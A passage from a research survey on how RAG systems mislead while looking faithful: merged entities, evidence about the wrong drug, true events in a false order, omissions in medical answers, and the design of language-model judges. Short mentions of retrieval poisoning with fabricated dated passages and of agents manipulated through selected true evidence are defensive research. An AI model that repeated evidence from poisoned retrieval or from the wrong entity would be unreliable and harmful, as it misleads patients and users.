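| Tulu-2, 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The two open models lost about 9 and 16 points, and ChatGPT lost 6. The last two columns show most of the reason. Llama's text almost always read as the life of one person but described 1.7 people on average, while ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person.

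Changing the measure also reversed the ranking of the two open models. Llama copied more sentences from the passages, which raised its FActScore, but Tulu was better at telling the people apart.

One of the merged texts begins with John Hemming, an explorer and historian born in 1935, but then gives him the grammar school of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third. Its FActScore was 100% and its D-FActScore was 71%. A reader would have little reason to suspect a mistake, since an explorer can have a physics degree.

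An automatic version of D-FActScore, which used GPT-3.5 to sort the facts and ChatGPT to verify them, gave the same Llama biographies 86.4%, 8 points higher than the annotators did. It therefore found only about half of the drop that the human scores showed. GPT-3.5 counted the biographies in each text to within 0.1 on average, so the system probably missed the errors later, when it chose a Wikipedia page or judged the facts against it.

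Chiang and Lee also ran the automatic version on all 500 names with five models. D-FActScore was lower than FActScore by 1.5 points for ChatGPT, 2.3 for Vicuna, 5.7 for Tulu and between 8 and 9 for both sizes of Llama. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did little better than the 13-billion-parameter one because it described more people per text without separating them properly. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the rates are not a guide to those of current models, but the flaw in FActScore doesn't depend on the model.

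### What grouping leaves unsolved

D-FActScore needs source material that is already sorted by person. Wikipedia mostly is, but a company's documents or the open web may not be. Chiang and Lee give the example of a doctoral student with no Wikipedia page. A checker would first have to work out whether a LinkedIn profile and several pages of academic papers belong to the same person.

D-FActScore's formula also leaves out the user's question. It links each group of facts to the person who fits it best, rather than the person the user asked about. Suppose a user asks about John Stewart the musician and gets an accurate biography of John Stewart the Northern Irish politician. The biography scores 100% because every fact in it fits the same person.

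The remedy is simpler when each question comes with a known article. *It's All Training* (2026), which describes a recipe for training language models, uses a version of FActScore that checks every fact against the one Wikipedia article about the person or thing in the prompt. That article would not support the facts about the other man in the merged Hanley biography. This works for evaluation because the researchers chose the article in advance. A live RAG system would have to identify the document about the right entity, which is the step that failed originally.

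### Models that copy well and still confuse people

Later in 2024, the AmbigDocs experiments by Lee and colleagues showed that models can copy faithfully from documents and still confuse entities. In every setting, at least 84% of the words in each model's answers came from the documents. Yet when the input contained documents about several entities and the prompt gave no worked examples, no model scored above 0.5 on a measure of whether an answer names each entity along with its fact. Given only one of the documents, all of the models scored between 0.70 and 0.80 on the same questions. They could find the fact, but often failed to connect it to the right entity when documents about other entities were present.

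A small Llama-2 model was asked when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph Grundy from 1929 to 1930. The model merged the two men, answering that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. A reader can tell from the dates that this is wrong because the terms are about a century apart, but the dates would not reveal the same mistake about two people who lived at the same time.

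The two studies tried worked examples and got different results. Lee and colleagues showed the models two examples whose answers listed every entity with its own fact, and GPT-4's score rose from 0.473 to 0.647. Chiang and Lee used examples with ambiguous names, but each sample answer described only one person. Compared with examples using unambiguous names, these raised D-FActScore slightly for three models and lowered it slightly for two. Models may need to see an answer that keeps the entities separate, and may learn little from an ambiguous name alone. But the studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

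A system can confuse two people even if their names are different. *MemFail* (2026), a set of tests for systems that store information about people, includes essays about one named person followed by questions that may name someone else. When they do, all the stored text is about the wrong person, and a system that answers from it makes a wrong-subject error without merging information about different people.

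### One drug's trial presented as another's

The same problem occurs in medicine, where the stakes are higher. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) studies clinical RAG systems that answer a question about drug X with evidence about drug Y, presented as if it were about X. The paper calls this failure "deceptive grounding", though its definition doesn't require an intent to deceive. Such an answer can cite real documents, be free of invented content and have a nearly perfect faithfulness score.

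An invented example shows how it can pass. A user asks whether drug X prevents relapses, and retrieval returns a report on a trial of drug Y. The model answers, "Drug X is a promising option. In a trial of 412 patients, relapses fell by a third." An extractor could turn the second sentence into either of these claims:

| Extracted claim | Does the report on drug Y support it? |
|---|---|
| "A trial of 412 patients found that relapses fell by a third" | Yes |
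| "A trial of drug X in 412 patients found that relapses fell by a third" | No |

If the extractor writes the first claim, even a perfect entailment model will accept it, because the drug's name is gone. If it writes the second, an entailment model can detect the mistake but may still accept the claim because it shares words with the source. Caruzzo and colleagues describe the failure as invisible to faithfulness checks, which is true only of claims that have lost their subject.

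The main experiment was a factorial benchmark, which varied several conditions in combination to separate their effects. Under the most adversarial conditions, the rate of deceptive grounding varied widely by model, from 8% to 87% across 13 models. These rates don't estimate how often the error occurs in ordinary use, because the conditions were meant to provoke it.

Models fine-tuned on medical or biomedical text also failed in this way, at rates of up to 86.7%, the top of the range. Caruzzo and colleagues conclude that specialisation amplifies the failure. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) offers a possible reason. It tested 28 models on whether they apply drug-safety rules to the right patients. The models were right in 57.7% of cases where a patient's details made a rule apply, but in only 37.1% of cases where the details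 meant that it no longer applied. The study suggests that specialist training may strengthen familiar links between drugs and risks without teaching a model when a rule does not apply. A model with such strong links might also attribute a finding about one drug to a related one, but neither study tested this explanation directly.

Caruzzo and colleagues then removed the entity-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. Wrong-subject errors disappeared, and every remaining failure was a confabulation, in which the model made up its evidence. Apparently the models tended to supply evidence either way, and used another subject's evidence when the documents contained it.

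This result complicates the usual advice to improve retrieval. Filtering out documents about other drugs removes the material for a wrong-subject error, but the model may invent a trial instead. That would still make detection easier, because an invented trial has no support in the documents, so novelty signals and entailment models are much more likely to catch it than a real trial of the wrong drug. The safest reply would be that the model found no evidence on drug X, but removing documents does not by itself produce that reply.

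The researchers measured deceptive grounding in a deployed system across 740 drug-disease pairs. The overall rate was 7.8%, but it was 13.6% for recently approved drugs. New drugs tend to have fewer published trials, so a search for one may return more documents about older, related drugs. This is only a plausible explanation for the higher rate, though it would fit the ablation.

### Checking the entity as well as the claim

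Caruzzo and colleagues propose entity-attribution verification, which checks whether the cited evidence applies to the entity in the question. Any check of this kind has to do four things:

1. Find the entity that the question is about.
2. Find the passage that each piece of evidence in the answer came from.
3. Work out which entity that passage is about.
4. Flag the evidence if it does not apply to the entity in the question.

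The passage must then both support the claim and concern the right subject. The trial of 412 patients meets the first requirement but not the second, because the passage is about drug Y. Unlike a faithfulness score, the check can catch this error because it takes the question as an input.

Measured against human labels, the check found 98.7% of deceptive grounding cases, and 97.0% of the answers it flagged were real cases. The researchers corrected these figures with inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to labelled items that were less likely to be sampled.

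Precision also depends on how common the error is. In 1,000 answers with an error rate of 7.8%, a check with those figures would catch 77 of the 78 faulty answers and raise about two false alarms. If the 97.0% precision came instead from data in which half the answers were faulty, the check would be wrongly flagging about 3% of sound answers. At an error rate of 7.8%, it would then raise about 28 false alarms alongside the 77 correct ones, and its precision would fall to 73%. A hospital with different drugs, documents and error rates would need to measure precision again.

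According to Caruzzo and colleagues, no existing evaluation framework includes such a check. D-FActScore does part of this by restricting each group of facts to one entity, but it doesn't require that entity to be the one in the question.

The benchmark *Attribute or Abstain* (Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed, 2026) used 150 queries to test three systems that research companies in six African countries. Its judge, a language model, labels a claim "wrong entity" if the source page describes a company other than the one the user asked about. When asked about a named company, one system, an agent called Konexium, often ran a general search and returned other firms. Asked about a fictitious agricultural company in Nigeria, it reported 17 real firms, nearly all offering services such as consulting or company registration.

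Many of those claims were true but answered the wrong question, like "Standard customers have 30 days". Konexium openly named the other firms, and the cited pages supported what it reported about them. On human-labelled claims, its precision was 97% when a claim only needed support from the cited page, and 50% when it also had to be about the right company. The two simpler systems had the same precision under both rules, so the page-only score did not show any of the difference between them and the agent.

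These figures have several caveats. The set contained only 38 usable claims from Konexium, and the first author founded the company that makes Konexium. Gibba and colleagues also treat the human labelling as having failed its quality check, because the two annotators gave the same label to 95% of the items and got two of five control items wrong.

### Where an entity check can go wrong

The annotators' mistakes show that people don't apply the entity rule automatically. They disagreed with the judge on 26 of 102 claims, and 18 of those disagreements concerned a page about a different company. Contrary to the written instructions, they had marked these claims as supported because the page described the company named in the claim. An automatic checker trained on such human labels would learn to ignore the error it is meant to find.

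The passage may not name its subject. If a heading names drug Y but the trial results are in the next chunk, the checker receives only a description of a trial of "the drug". It could then make the same mistake as the answering model and attribute the results to the drug in the question.

Checkers also have difficulty deciding whether two names refer to the same thing. A drug usually has a generic name and one or more brand names, so a checker that compares only spelling will raise false alarms. A language model can recognise such pairs, but it may also match names too readily. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), a study of how models rely on memory when a text lacks evidence, slightly altered the names of public figures. Claude Sonnet 5.5 treated 66.0% of the altered names as referring to the famous person, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for 95.3%. This is helpful when a user has mistyped a name,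 but dangerous when two different drugs or companies have similar names.

Extra context can make a bad match look reasonable. In an example from *Cost-Efficient RAG for Entity Matching with LLMs* (2026), a model had to decide whether two software products were the same. The retrieved background included a barely relevant definition of "landscape architect". The model classified the products as the same, reasoning that landscape architecture relates to design, that both products might serve design purposes, and that they had the same manufacturer.

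Sometimes evidence about another subject does apply. A trial of a whole class of drugs may be good evidence about drug X, and so may a trial of X combined with Y, within limits. A rule that rejects every passage about another drug would also wrongly flag an answer that openly says no trials of X exist but a related drug reduced relapses. The checker has to judge whether the answer presents evidence about another drug as evidence about X, and whether a careful reader would accept applying it to X. This takes medical knowledge as well as a comparison of names.

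A model may know the relevant facts without using them. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) tested whether models could judge combinations of a drug, a dose and a condition. Nearly all of them scored at least 0.96 on separate questions about the underlying facts, yet average accuracy on the main task was 0.04 and the best result was 0.19. Their answers agreed 87% of the time when the researchers repeated the questions, so asking again would seldom have exposed the mistake. The tests used older models such as GPT-4o and o3, and newer ones may do much better. Even so, developers shouldn't assume that a model can check a combination just because it knows each part.

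*MedRAGChecker* (2026), a claim-by-claim checker for biomedical RAG, adds a structured database of drugs and diseases because a passage can appear to support a treatment claim that conflicts with known medical facts. The database could expose an answer that recommends drug X for a disease it doesn't treat. But if X does treat the disease, the answer matches the database, and the checker can still miss that the trial cited as evidence for X tested drug Y.

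### Wrong years, rows and jurisdictions

The same error occurs when the evidence is about the right entity but comes from the wrong year. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), a method for handling conflicting documents, gives the example of a 2015 guideline that recommends 50 mg of a drug and a 2026 guideline that recommends 100 mg. If a user asks for the current dose and the model answers "50 mg", the context supports the number and the drug is correct, so an entity check that compares only drug names will pass the answer.

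Comparing dates would catch the error if the dates are reliable. The method also covers cases where an attacker adds a passage describing a made-up revision with explicit dates. If retrieval returns only the attacker's consistent false version, no check that relies on the retrieved passages can recover the original dose.

Lists and tables put many subjects close together, which makes it easy to take a fact from the wrong row. Gibba and colleagues examined 19 failures in the two simpler systems and traced five to similar names on directory pages. In one, the question was about Dana Pharmaceuticals, but the cited list named Dana Drugs Limited. In six more, the systems used a page about the right company and gave the location of a factory, a shop or a job advert as the city where the company was based.

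When a document covers several jurisdictions, an answer can take a fact from the wrong one, just as it can take a value from the wrong row of a table. The employment-law answer that gave the FEHA the ADA's employee threshold is an example, since the FEHA is a California law and the ADA is a federal one.

Evidence therefore has to match more than the name in a question. It has to fit whatever subject, date, place and group of people the question specifies. Users often leave some of these out. Someone who asks for the dose of a drug usually means the current dose in their own country, for a patient like the one they have in mind. A checker can't compare the evidence with an unstated condition unless the system infers it from the conversation or asks the user.

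The mismatch can also arise before the model writes its answer. Some systems extract the relevant evidence from the passages, then answer from the extract. *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes cases where ordinary extraction produced evidence about a different work and year, or credited Michael Tippett's opera *The Midsummer Marriage* to Benjamin Britten. If a checker then compares the answer with the extract instead of the original passages, the wrong answer "Benjamin Britten" is fully supported.

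## True statements whose order, connection or selection misleads

An answer can mislead even when every sentence in it is true of the right person or thing, because the order of the sentences, a link between them or a missing fact can give the reader a false account. Such an answer contains no false claim for a checker to find, unlike a wrong-subject error in which the claim still names its subject.

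### Meaning that depends on other sentences

Suppose a bank's internal assistant receives this invented passage:

> Ms Okoro opened her account in 2019. She missed four payments over the winter. Ms Hale, the branch manager, closed the account in March. Ms Okoro complained to the regulator in April. The regulator found no fault with the bank.

A colleague asks about the dispute. Each of these answers misleads in a different way:

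| What misleads | Answer | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Order | "Ms Okoro complained to the regulator. Ms Hale closed the account." | Ms Hale closed the account after the complaint, perhaps in revenge |
| Pronoun | "Ms Hale is the branch manager. She missed four payments over the winter." | Ms Hale missed the payments |
| Connecting word | "Ms Hale closed the account because Ms Okoro complained to the regulator." | The complaint caused the closure |
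| Omission | "Ms Hale closed the account. Ms Okoro complained to the regulator." | The regulator has not ruled yet |

The order answer and the omission answer consist of the same two sentences. The passage entails both sentences, so a checker that scores them separately and averages the results gives both answers full marks. An average doesn't depend on order, so a ten-sentence answer gets the same score in all 3,628,800 possible orders.

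A checker should reject the pronoun answer if it resolves "she" in the answer to Ms Hale. But a checker that receives only the second sentence will match it to an identical sentence in the passage, where "she" means Ms Okoro.

A checker that tests the whole sentence "Ms Hale closed the account because Ms Okoro complained to the regulator" can reject it, since the closure came a month before the complaint. But a claim extractor may remove the false causal link before the checking step. *Don't Scroll Back* (2026), a study of dialogue summaries, prompts a model to extract facts and to split claims at words such as "because", "so", "after" and "before" when each part can be verified separately. That would leave "Ms Hale closed the account" and "Ms Okoro complained to the regulator", which are both true.

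A checker can catch the false order, the wrong pronoun and the false cause using only the passage and the complete answer. To catch the omission, it must also look for facts missing from the answer, and it needs the question to determine which of them matter. The regulator's finding matters to someone who asks whether the bank behaved properly, but not to someone who asks who closed the account.

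### Summaries that copy every word

Before language models wrote most automatic summaries, many systems were extractive, copying sentences or clauses from the source. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) tested the assumption that this copying prevents unfaithful summaries, using 1,600 summaries that 16 extractive systems made from 100 news articles.

One article reports that most climbers who try to reach the top of Mount Everest fail. It then says that they leave behind thousands of pounds of trash, and "that's why" an Indian army team plans to bring down at least 4,000 kilograms of waste. One system copied the sentences about the failed climbs and the army team but skipped the one about the trash. In its summary, "that's why" refers to the failed climbs, so the army seems to be collecting waste because so few people reach the top.

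A second system put the fragment "More than 200 climbers have died" just before "to clean up the trash". According to the article, the climbers died trying to climb the mountain, but the summary reads as if they died cleaning it. A third system's summary opens with "But they do leave their trash", so the reader can't tell who "they" are or what the "but" contrasts with.

Every word in these summaries appears in the article, so a novelty signal would not flag them. A checker that tests each copied sentence separately would find it in the source.

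Two annotators labelled each summary for five kinds of problem:

| Problem | Zhang and colleagues' term | Summaries | Does the article entail the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pronoun or similar phrase refers to the wrong thing | Incorrect coreference | 63 (3.9%) | No |
| A pronoun or similar phrase has no clear referent | Incomplete coreference | 247 (15.4%) | Yes |
| A connecting word or fragment makes a false link | Incorrect discourse | 18 (1.1%) | No |
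| A connecting word or fragment lacks the text it depends on | Incomplete discourse | 171 (10.7%) | Yes |
| The summary misleads in some other way | Misleading information | 79 (4.9%) | Yes |

At least one problem appeared in 484 summaries (30.3%). Most of the problems left the reader confused rather than misinformed, so 30.3% is not the rate of false summaries. At most 81 summaries (5.1%) had a wrong reference or a false link, the two problems that stop the source from entailing the summary.

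Two systems that chose text for its overlap with a human-written summary had the most problems. A rule that copied the first three sentences of each article had the fewest, probably because opening sentences usually belong together.

Zhang and colleagues then correlated five existing measures with the number of problem types that annotators found in each summary. A correlation of 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. Two entailment checks, DAE and FactCC, scored 0.05 and 0.11. QuestEval, which generates questions and compares the answers, scored 0.17. ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, scored −0.04. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context, had the highest correlation, at 0.37.

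Their own measure, ExtEval, adds up four checks:

1. A program groups the phrases that refer to the same thing, once in the article and once in the summary. ExtEval flags a phrase that belongs to different groups in the two texts.
2. It flags a summary that first mentions something with a pronoun or a phrase like "the team" when the article had introduced it earlier.
3. It flags connecting words and sentence fragments that have lost the neighbouring text they need.
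4. It measures how far the summary's average sentiment differs from the article's.

ExtEval's correlation with the annotators was 0.54. Its check for wrong references was right in 28 of the 32 cases it flagged, but it found only 47% of the cases that annotators marked. For the "misleading information" category, the correlation was 0.04. ExtEval mostly detects gaps that show in the grammar, but a summary written in complete sentences can still leave out an article's main point. All the checks except the one for sentiment also require copied text, so a developer can't apply them directly to answers a model has written in its own words.

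### True events in a false order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, isolated the problem of order in a benchmark called MontageLie. They started with literary texts and television transcripts that already had summaries, then made false versions of each summary in three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini listed the events in the summary in chronological order.
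2. A program shuffled the list.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote a new summary one event at a time. At each step, the prompt told it that the next event happened after everything written so far.

The degree of shuffling, D, is the share of event pairs that are in the wrong order. For n events,

D = (pairs in the wrong order) / [n(n − 1)/2].

Zheng and colleagues made one lie at each of four levels of difficulty. Ten events form 45 pairs, so the levels work out as follows for a ten-event summary:

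| Level | D | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80–0.90 | 36–40 |
| Medium | 0.55–0.65 | 25–29 |
| Hard | 0.30–0.40 | 14–18 |
| Extreme | 0.05–0.15 | 3–6 |

Each of the benchmark's 1,303 instances contains a source, its true summary, four lies, and a rewording of each of the five summaries that keeps the meaning but changes the style of narration, for example by using a flashback. Annotators checked 200 of the lies. At every level, they judged that at least 96% changed the meaning of the true summary and at least 98% left the events intact.

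Zheng and colleagues report AUC out of 100, so guessing gives 50:

| Detector | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| SummaC, simpler version | 51.13 | 51.69 | 51.96 | 51.70 | 51.62 |
| AlignScore | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini judging the whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |

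FActScore performed almost exactly at chance, as expected for a method that checks each fact independently. It gave high scores to both true summaries and lies. SummaC and AlignScore often gave low scores to both, so they were also failing on these long texts for other reasons.

AlignScore's average looks slightly better than chance, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that whole sentences keep more information than atomic facts. But AlignScore's AUC hardly changes from level to level, and a method that detected false order should have a higher AUC with 40 reversed pairs than with three. A simple count of shared words also stayed near 54 at every level. Both methods may be responding to differences in wording between the original summaries and GPT-4o-mini's prose.

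GPT-4o-mini did better on the heavily shuffled lies than on the lightly shuffled ones, which suggests that it used order when it read the whole text, but it was still far from reliable. Among the other models that judged whole texts, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged 63.49 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 averaged 58.71.

The detectors also gave similar scores to true summaries and their reworded versions. Zheng and colleagues count this as a strength, since telling events out of order, as in a flashback, is not an error. But a detector that ignores order would give similar scores anyway, so the result is weak evidence that it handles flashbacks correctly.

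### Adding order to the score

Zheng and colleagues' remedy, DoveScore, separates events from descriptive facts, such as "Octopuses have three hearts", which have no place in a sequence. A language model checks each fact against the source, which gives S_E, the share of events that pass, and S_D, the share of descriptive facts that pass. The model then sorts the correct events twice, by their order in the source's chronology and by their order in the text under test. The order score is S_O = 1 − D, and the final score is

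DoveScore = α × S_E × S_O + (1 − α) × S_D,

where α is the share of facts that are events.

In their example, the source says that Mike hit Amy, the couple broke up, and Amy later went to the movies with John. The text under test says that Amy, a beautiful girl, went to the movies with John, that Mike hit her, and that they broke up. This suggests that the outing provoked the violence. The source supports all three events and the one descriptive fact, so a method that checks only facts would give the text a score of 1. Two of the three pairs of events are in the wrong order, so S_O is 1/3 and the DoveScore is

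3/4 × 1 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.5.

Using GPT-4o-mini for every step, DoveScore reached an average AUC of 65.25 on MontageLie. It scored 14.8 points above FActScore with the same model, but only about one point above the same model judging the whole text. At the extreme level, DoveScore fell to 57.87, slightly below the whole-text judge.

The formula helps explain the weak result at that level. Suppose a false summary contains ten events and no descriptive facts, and puts three of the 45 pairs of events in the wrong order. It loses 3/45 of its score and gets 0.93. If the model wrongly rejects one event in the true summary, the true summary gets 0.90 and ranks below the false one. Zheng and colleagues identify sorting as a critical step that needs more research.

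DoveScore treats every pair of events as equally important. In a ten-event account of the bank dispute, putting the complaint just before the closure would reverse one pair and lower the score by about 2%, even though that change can make a routine closure look like revenge.

Statements in the correct order can still be wrongly connected. "Ms Hale closed the account because Ms Okoro had missed four payments" follows the order in the passage, but the passage never states the reason. Most readers would assume it, so the designer of a checker has to decide how strict to make it. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) includes a checklist that language-model judges use to check whether a conversation supports the causal, temporal and logical relationships asserted in a summary. A revision relaxed this check because human annotators had accepted looser phrasing.

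Models can also confuse different uses of "because". *DiscoTrack* (2025), a test of how well models follow the relations between parts of a text, contrasts "Kim fell because Mary pushed her" with "this hat will fit because I've had the same one before". Having owned the same hat is a reason to believe that this one will fit, but it doesn't make it fit. GPT-5 labelled 222 causal links as the second kind. A judge that confuses the two might accept evidence for a claim as the cause of an event.

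### Evidence from newer models

MontageLie's lies are machine-generated, so they may differ from the mistakes that RAG systems make by accident. The models tested are also old (GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024), and nobody seems to have published a rerun with current ones. The closest newer evidence comes from different tasks.

In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models true statements, none of which was enough to establish a rumour on its own. Most of the models usually accepted the rumours anyway, and judge models reviewing the same evidence still accepted 57.7% to 69.5% of them. *VisualMontage* (2026) applies the same kind of test to sequences of real images.

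*Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests order more directly with ChronoFake, a benchmark of 30,706 articles built from dated events in Wikipedia. In 9,925 of the articles, the events are real but the order is false. The true articles are split almost evenly between plain chronological accounts and accounts with flashbacks, so a detector can't treat every departure from chronological order as an error.

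One false article places the opening of a post office in Ebor after its closure in 1869 and its reopening in 1910. The post office actually opened in 1868. A checker that looks up each event separately can confirm that all three happened. It may also retrieve evidence from the wrong period, since documents about one closure or opening tend to resemble documents about another.

Their detector uses GPT-5.4-mini to work out the order of events an article asserts, gathers dated evidence for each event and compares the two timelines. It classified 89.2% of the articles correctly, compared with 81.9% for the best earlier detector. Calling every article true would be right 67.7% of the time. When they trained the new detector on two other news collections and tested it on ChronoFake, its accuracy was 69.7%, barely above that baseline.

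The best earlier detector, DRES, uses only the article's text. It may have relied on conflicting dates within an article or traces of the rewriting. Some of the other scores on ChronoFake could come from the same clues, which would help explain why the new detector did so poorly without training on these articles. The study does not report how well a plain language-model judge does when given a whole article and the evidence, so it doesn't show how much the judges in MontageLie would improve with newer models.

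### Accurate medical answers that mislead patients

Omission is harder to study by shuffling events, but medical search provides realistic examples. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* that an answer can match its sources sentence by sentence and still give a patient a different impression than the sources would. They tested Google's AI Overview and Perplexity, which both write answers from retrieved pages.

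Some of their queries concerned 13 diagnoses that the medical literature largely treats as controversial. Every answer mentioned the controversy when the query was just the name of the condition, but only 56% of Google's answers and 69% of Perplexity's did when the query asked for its symptoms. The sources discussed the controversy, but the services often left it out when the question took the diagnosis for granted.

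Wong and colleagues also asked about the complications of 28 medical procedures. Only 4% of Google's answers and 5% of Perplexity's included how rare the complications were, and 6% and 10%, respectively, included the procedure's benefits. A patient could read an accurate list of complications and still overestimate the danger.

Google and Perplexity cited mostly different pages depending on whether they were asked why a procedure is safe or why it is dangerous. On average, only 16% of the pages that Google cited for either version of a question appeared in both answers, compared with 31% for Perplexity. Comparing an answer with the retrieved context can't reveal missing facts if they are on pages that the system didn't retrieve.

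When asked whether to get a double mastectomy for cancer, Google answered that many patients choose one for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer's return. The cited page also says that the operation offers no preventive benefit over less invasive surgery, except for high-risk patients with specific genetic mutations. The statement about patients' reasons is true, but leaving out this fact makes it sound like a medical reason to have the operation.

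Another example may be an ordinary unsupported claim. Google answered a question about antibiotics and colon cancer by saying that antibiotics "can slightly increase the risk". Wong and colleagues describe the sentence as truthful but misleading because the studies found an association without establishing a cause. A strict checker could reject it because "increase" states a cause. An evaluation prompt in *LOOMSUM* (2026), a study of summaries that combine tables with text, applies this standard by requiring stronger evidence for causal wording than for correlation.

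The percentages describe what the answers left out, and Wong and colleagues did not measure what patients concluded from those answers. GPT-4o did most of the labelling, and the researchers spot-checked its labels. The services have changed since 2025, so current rates may differ.

Research on news suggests ways to look for omissions. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) pairs news previews with their full context, and keeps only stories whose previews readers can't interpret properly without further information, such as why the event happened. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts omissions in news into eight types, including missing background, comparative data and consequences. A RAG checker could look for these types of information in the retrieved passages. It would need to read the passages in full, because *RCMN* (2026), a benchmark of misleading public messages, found that models were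 much less reliable at identifying how a message misleads when that depended on omitted information.

### Is misleading selection unfaithful?

Under the strict definition of faithfulness, a summary that leaves out a benefit or a controversy is still faithful if the source supports every statement in it, and the omission is a fault of communication. Zhang and colleagues count incomplete and misleading summaries as entailed, and they consider these faults less severe than wrong references or false links.

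Keeping omissions out of the faithfulness score also makes practical sense, because every useful answer leaves out most of its source material and people disagree about which omissions mislead. In the extractive study, the two annotators agreed on only 79 of the 149 summaries that at least one of them marked as misleading, even after seeing each other's answers.

The objection is weaker for false order and false links. Readers normally assume that events happened in the order an account presents them, unless the text indicates otherwise. If faithfulness applies to the answer as a whole, the source has to support that order too. The answer that suggests the closure followed the complaint contradicts the bank passage, so it is unfaithful even though both of its sentences are true. A stricter reader could reply that the answer never states this sequence, so annotation rules need to specify whether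 implied order counts.

The narrow definition determines only what to call an omission. Even if the answer gets a high faithfulness score, the patient who asks about a double mastectomy still lacks the fact that matters most to the decision. A developer who wants to catch this needs a separate check for whether anything left out would change what a reasonable reader concludes or does. That check needs the question and the full passages, and often some idea of why the user is asking.

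Wong and colleagues also consider the view that a system should return exactly what the user asked for. A patient who asks about complications may already know the benefits, and unrequested information can be patronising or distracting. They reply that people searching for health information tend to favour what confirms their beliefs, that health literacy doesn't fully prevent this, and that clinicians and researchers can use specialist tools. This reply is more convincing as an argument for adding a short warning than for adding a long list of extra facts. When someone asks about the symptoms of a condition, a system needs only one sentence to add that doctors dispute the diagnosis, and a reader who already knows can skip it.

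## Language-model judges and the benchmarks that test them

A language-model judge can read the user's question, the retrieved passages and the whole answer in a single prompt, which is enough information to catch most errors built from correct source material. When a Business customer asks the question, the judge can infer that a bare "30 days" is a claim about Business customers, and that "Standard customers have 30 days" doesn't answer the question. It can also detect that two true sentences about a bank account are in a misleading order. The proof that a detector must misjudge one of two customers no longer applies, because the judge's input changes with the question.

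Judges still cannot detect errors that come from outdated or unretrieved pages. A judge can also miss an error when it has the information needed to catch it, as the whole-text judges in MontageLie often did with lightly shuffled stories. Many common designs make this worse by discarding part of the information before the judge gives a verdict.

### Two prompts for the same reply

Suppose a developer gives a judge the refund passage, the Business customer's question and the system's reply. The developer could add either of these instructions:

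The support prompt is "Does the passage support every statement in the reply?" The answer prompt is "According to the passage, does the reply correctly tell this user what they asked?"

A judge that never made a mistake would give these verdicts:

| Reply | Support prompt | Answer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Business customers have 14 days" | Pass | Pass |
| "Business customers have 30 days" | Fail | Fail |
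| "30 days" | Depends on how the judge reads it | Fail |
| "Standard customers have 30 days" | Pass | Fail |
| "Business customers have 14 days and must return the original packaging" | Fail | Probably pass |

With the support prompt, the judge passes "Standard customers have 30 days" even though its input includes the question. With the answer prompt, it rejects that reply but may pass the one with the invented packaging rule, because that reply gives the customer the right deadline. A developer therefore needs both prompts and should keep the two verdicts separate so that a failure shows what went wrong.

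Published prompts mostly resemble the support prompt. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called TRIVIA+ and tested a judge on it. They gave the judge the question but told it only to decide whether the article supports every part of the answer. Their human annotators followed the same standard, with instructions not to penalise an answer for lack of relevance if the article supported its facts. A judge that rejected "Standard customers have 30 days" would lose marks on this benchmark.

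In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) told their judge to mark anything incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the question. But the benchmark takes its labels from older datasets. For answers to questions with supplied passages, the labels come from RAGTruth, whose annotators marked only conflicts and baseless content. A judge that follows the instruction to mark irrelevant content could therefore score lower, even when marking it helps the user.

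A judge could also answer the question from the passage before it sees the reply, then compare the two answers. A judge that has already answered "14 days" might be less likely to accept "30 days" just because that number is in the passage. But if the judge and the answering model are the same model, they may misread the passage in the same way.

### Splitting the answer and averaging the verdicts

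Ragas loses information twice. It judges each statement separately, without the question, and then averages the verdicts.

Tamber and colleagues compared judges that checked separate claims with judges that read whole summaries. For the first method, they used the Ragas prompt on claims that another model had extracted. For the second, they tried two other prompts, one requesting a structured verdict and one requesting step-by-step reasoning. These are average balanced accuracies on four collections of summaries:

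| Judge | Separate claims | Whole summary, structured verdict | Whole summary, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 76.6% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini | 72.1% | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 72.3% | 74.4% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.2% |

The three stronger models did better with the whole summary, while the small model did much better with separate claims. The prompts also differ in other ways, so splitting the summary into claims may not explain the entire gap.

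Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, got better results from splitting, using GPT-4o mini for every step:

1. The model splits each sentence of the answer into claims and keeps negations, quantities and dates.
2. It tests each claim against overlapping chunks of 25 sentences. A contradiction in one chunk outweighs support in any other.
3. It tests the claim again against the full context, with the most relevant chunk as a hint if the second step found one.
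4. It marks the whole answer as faulty if any claim fails.

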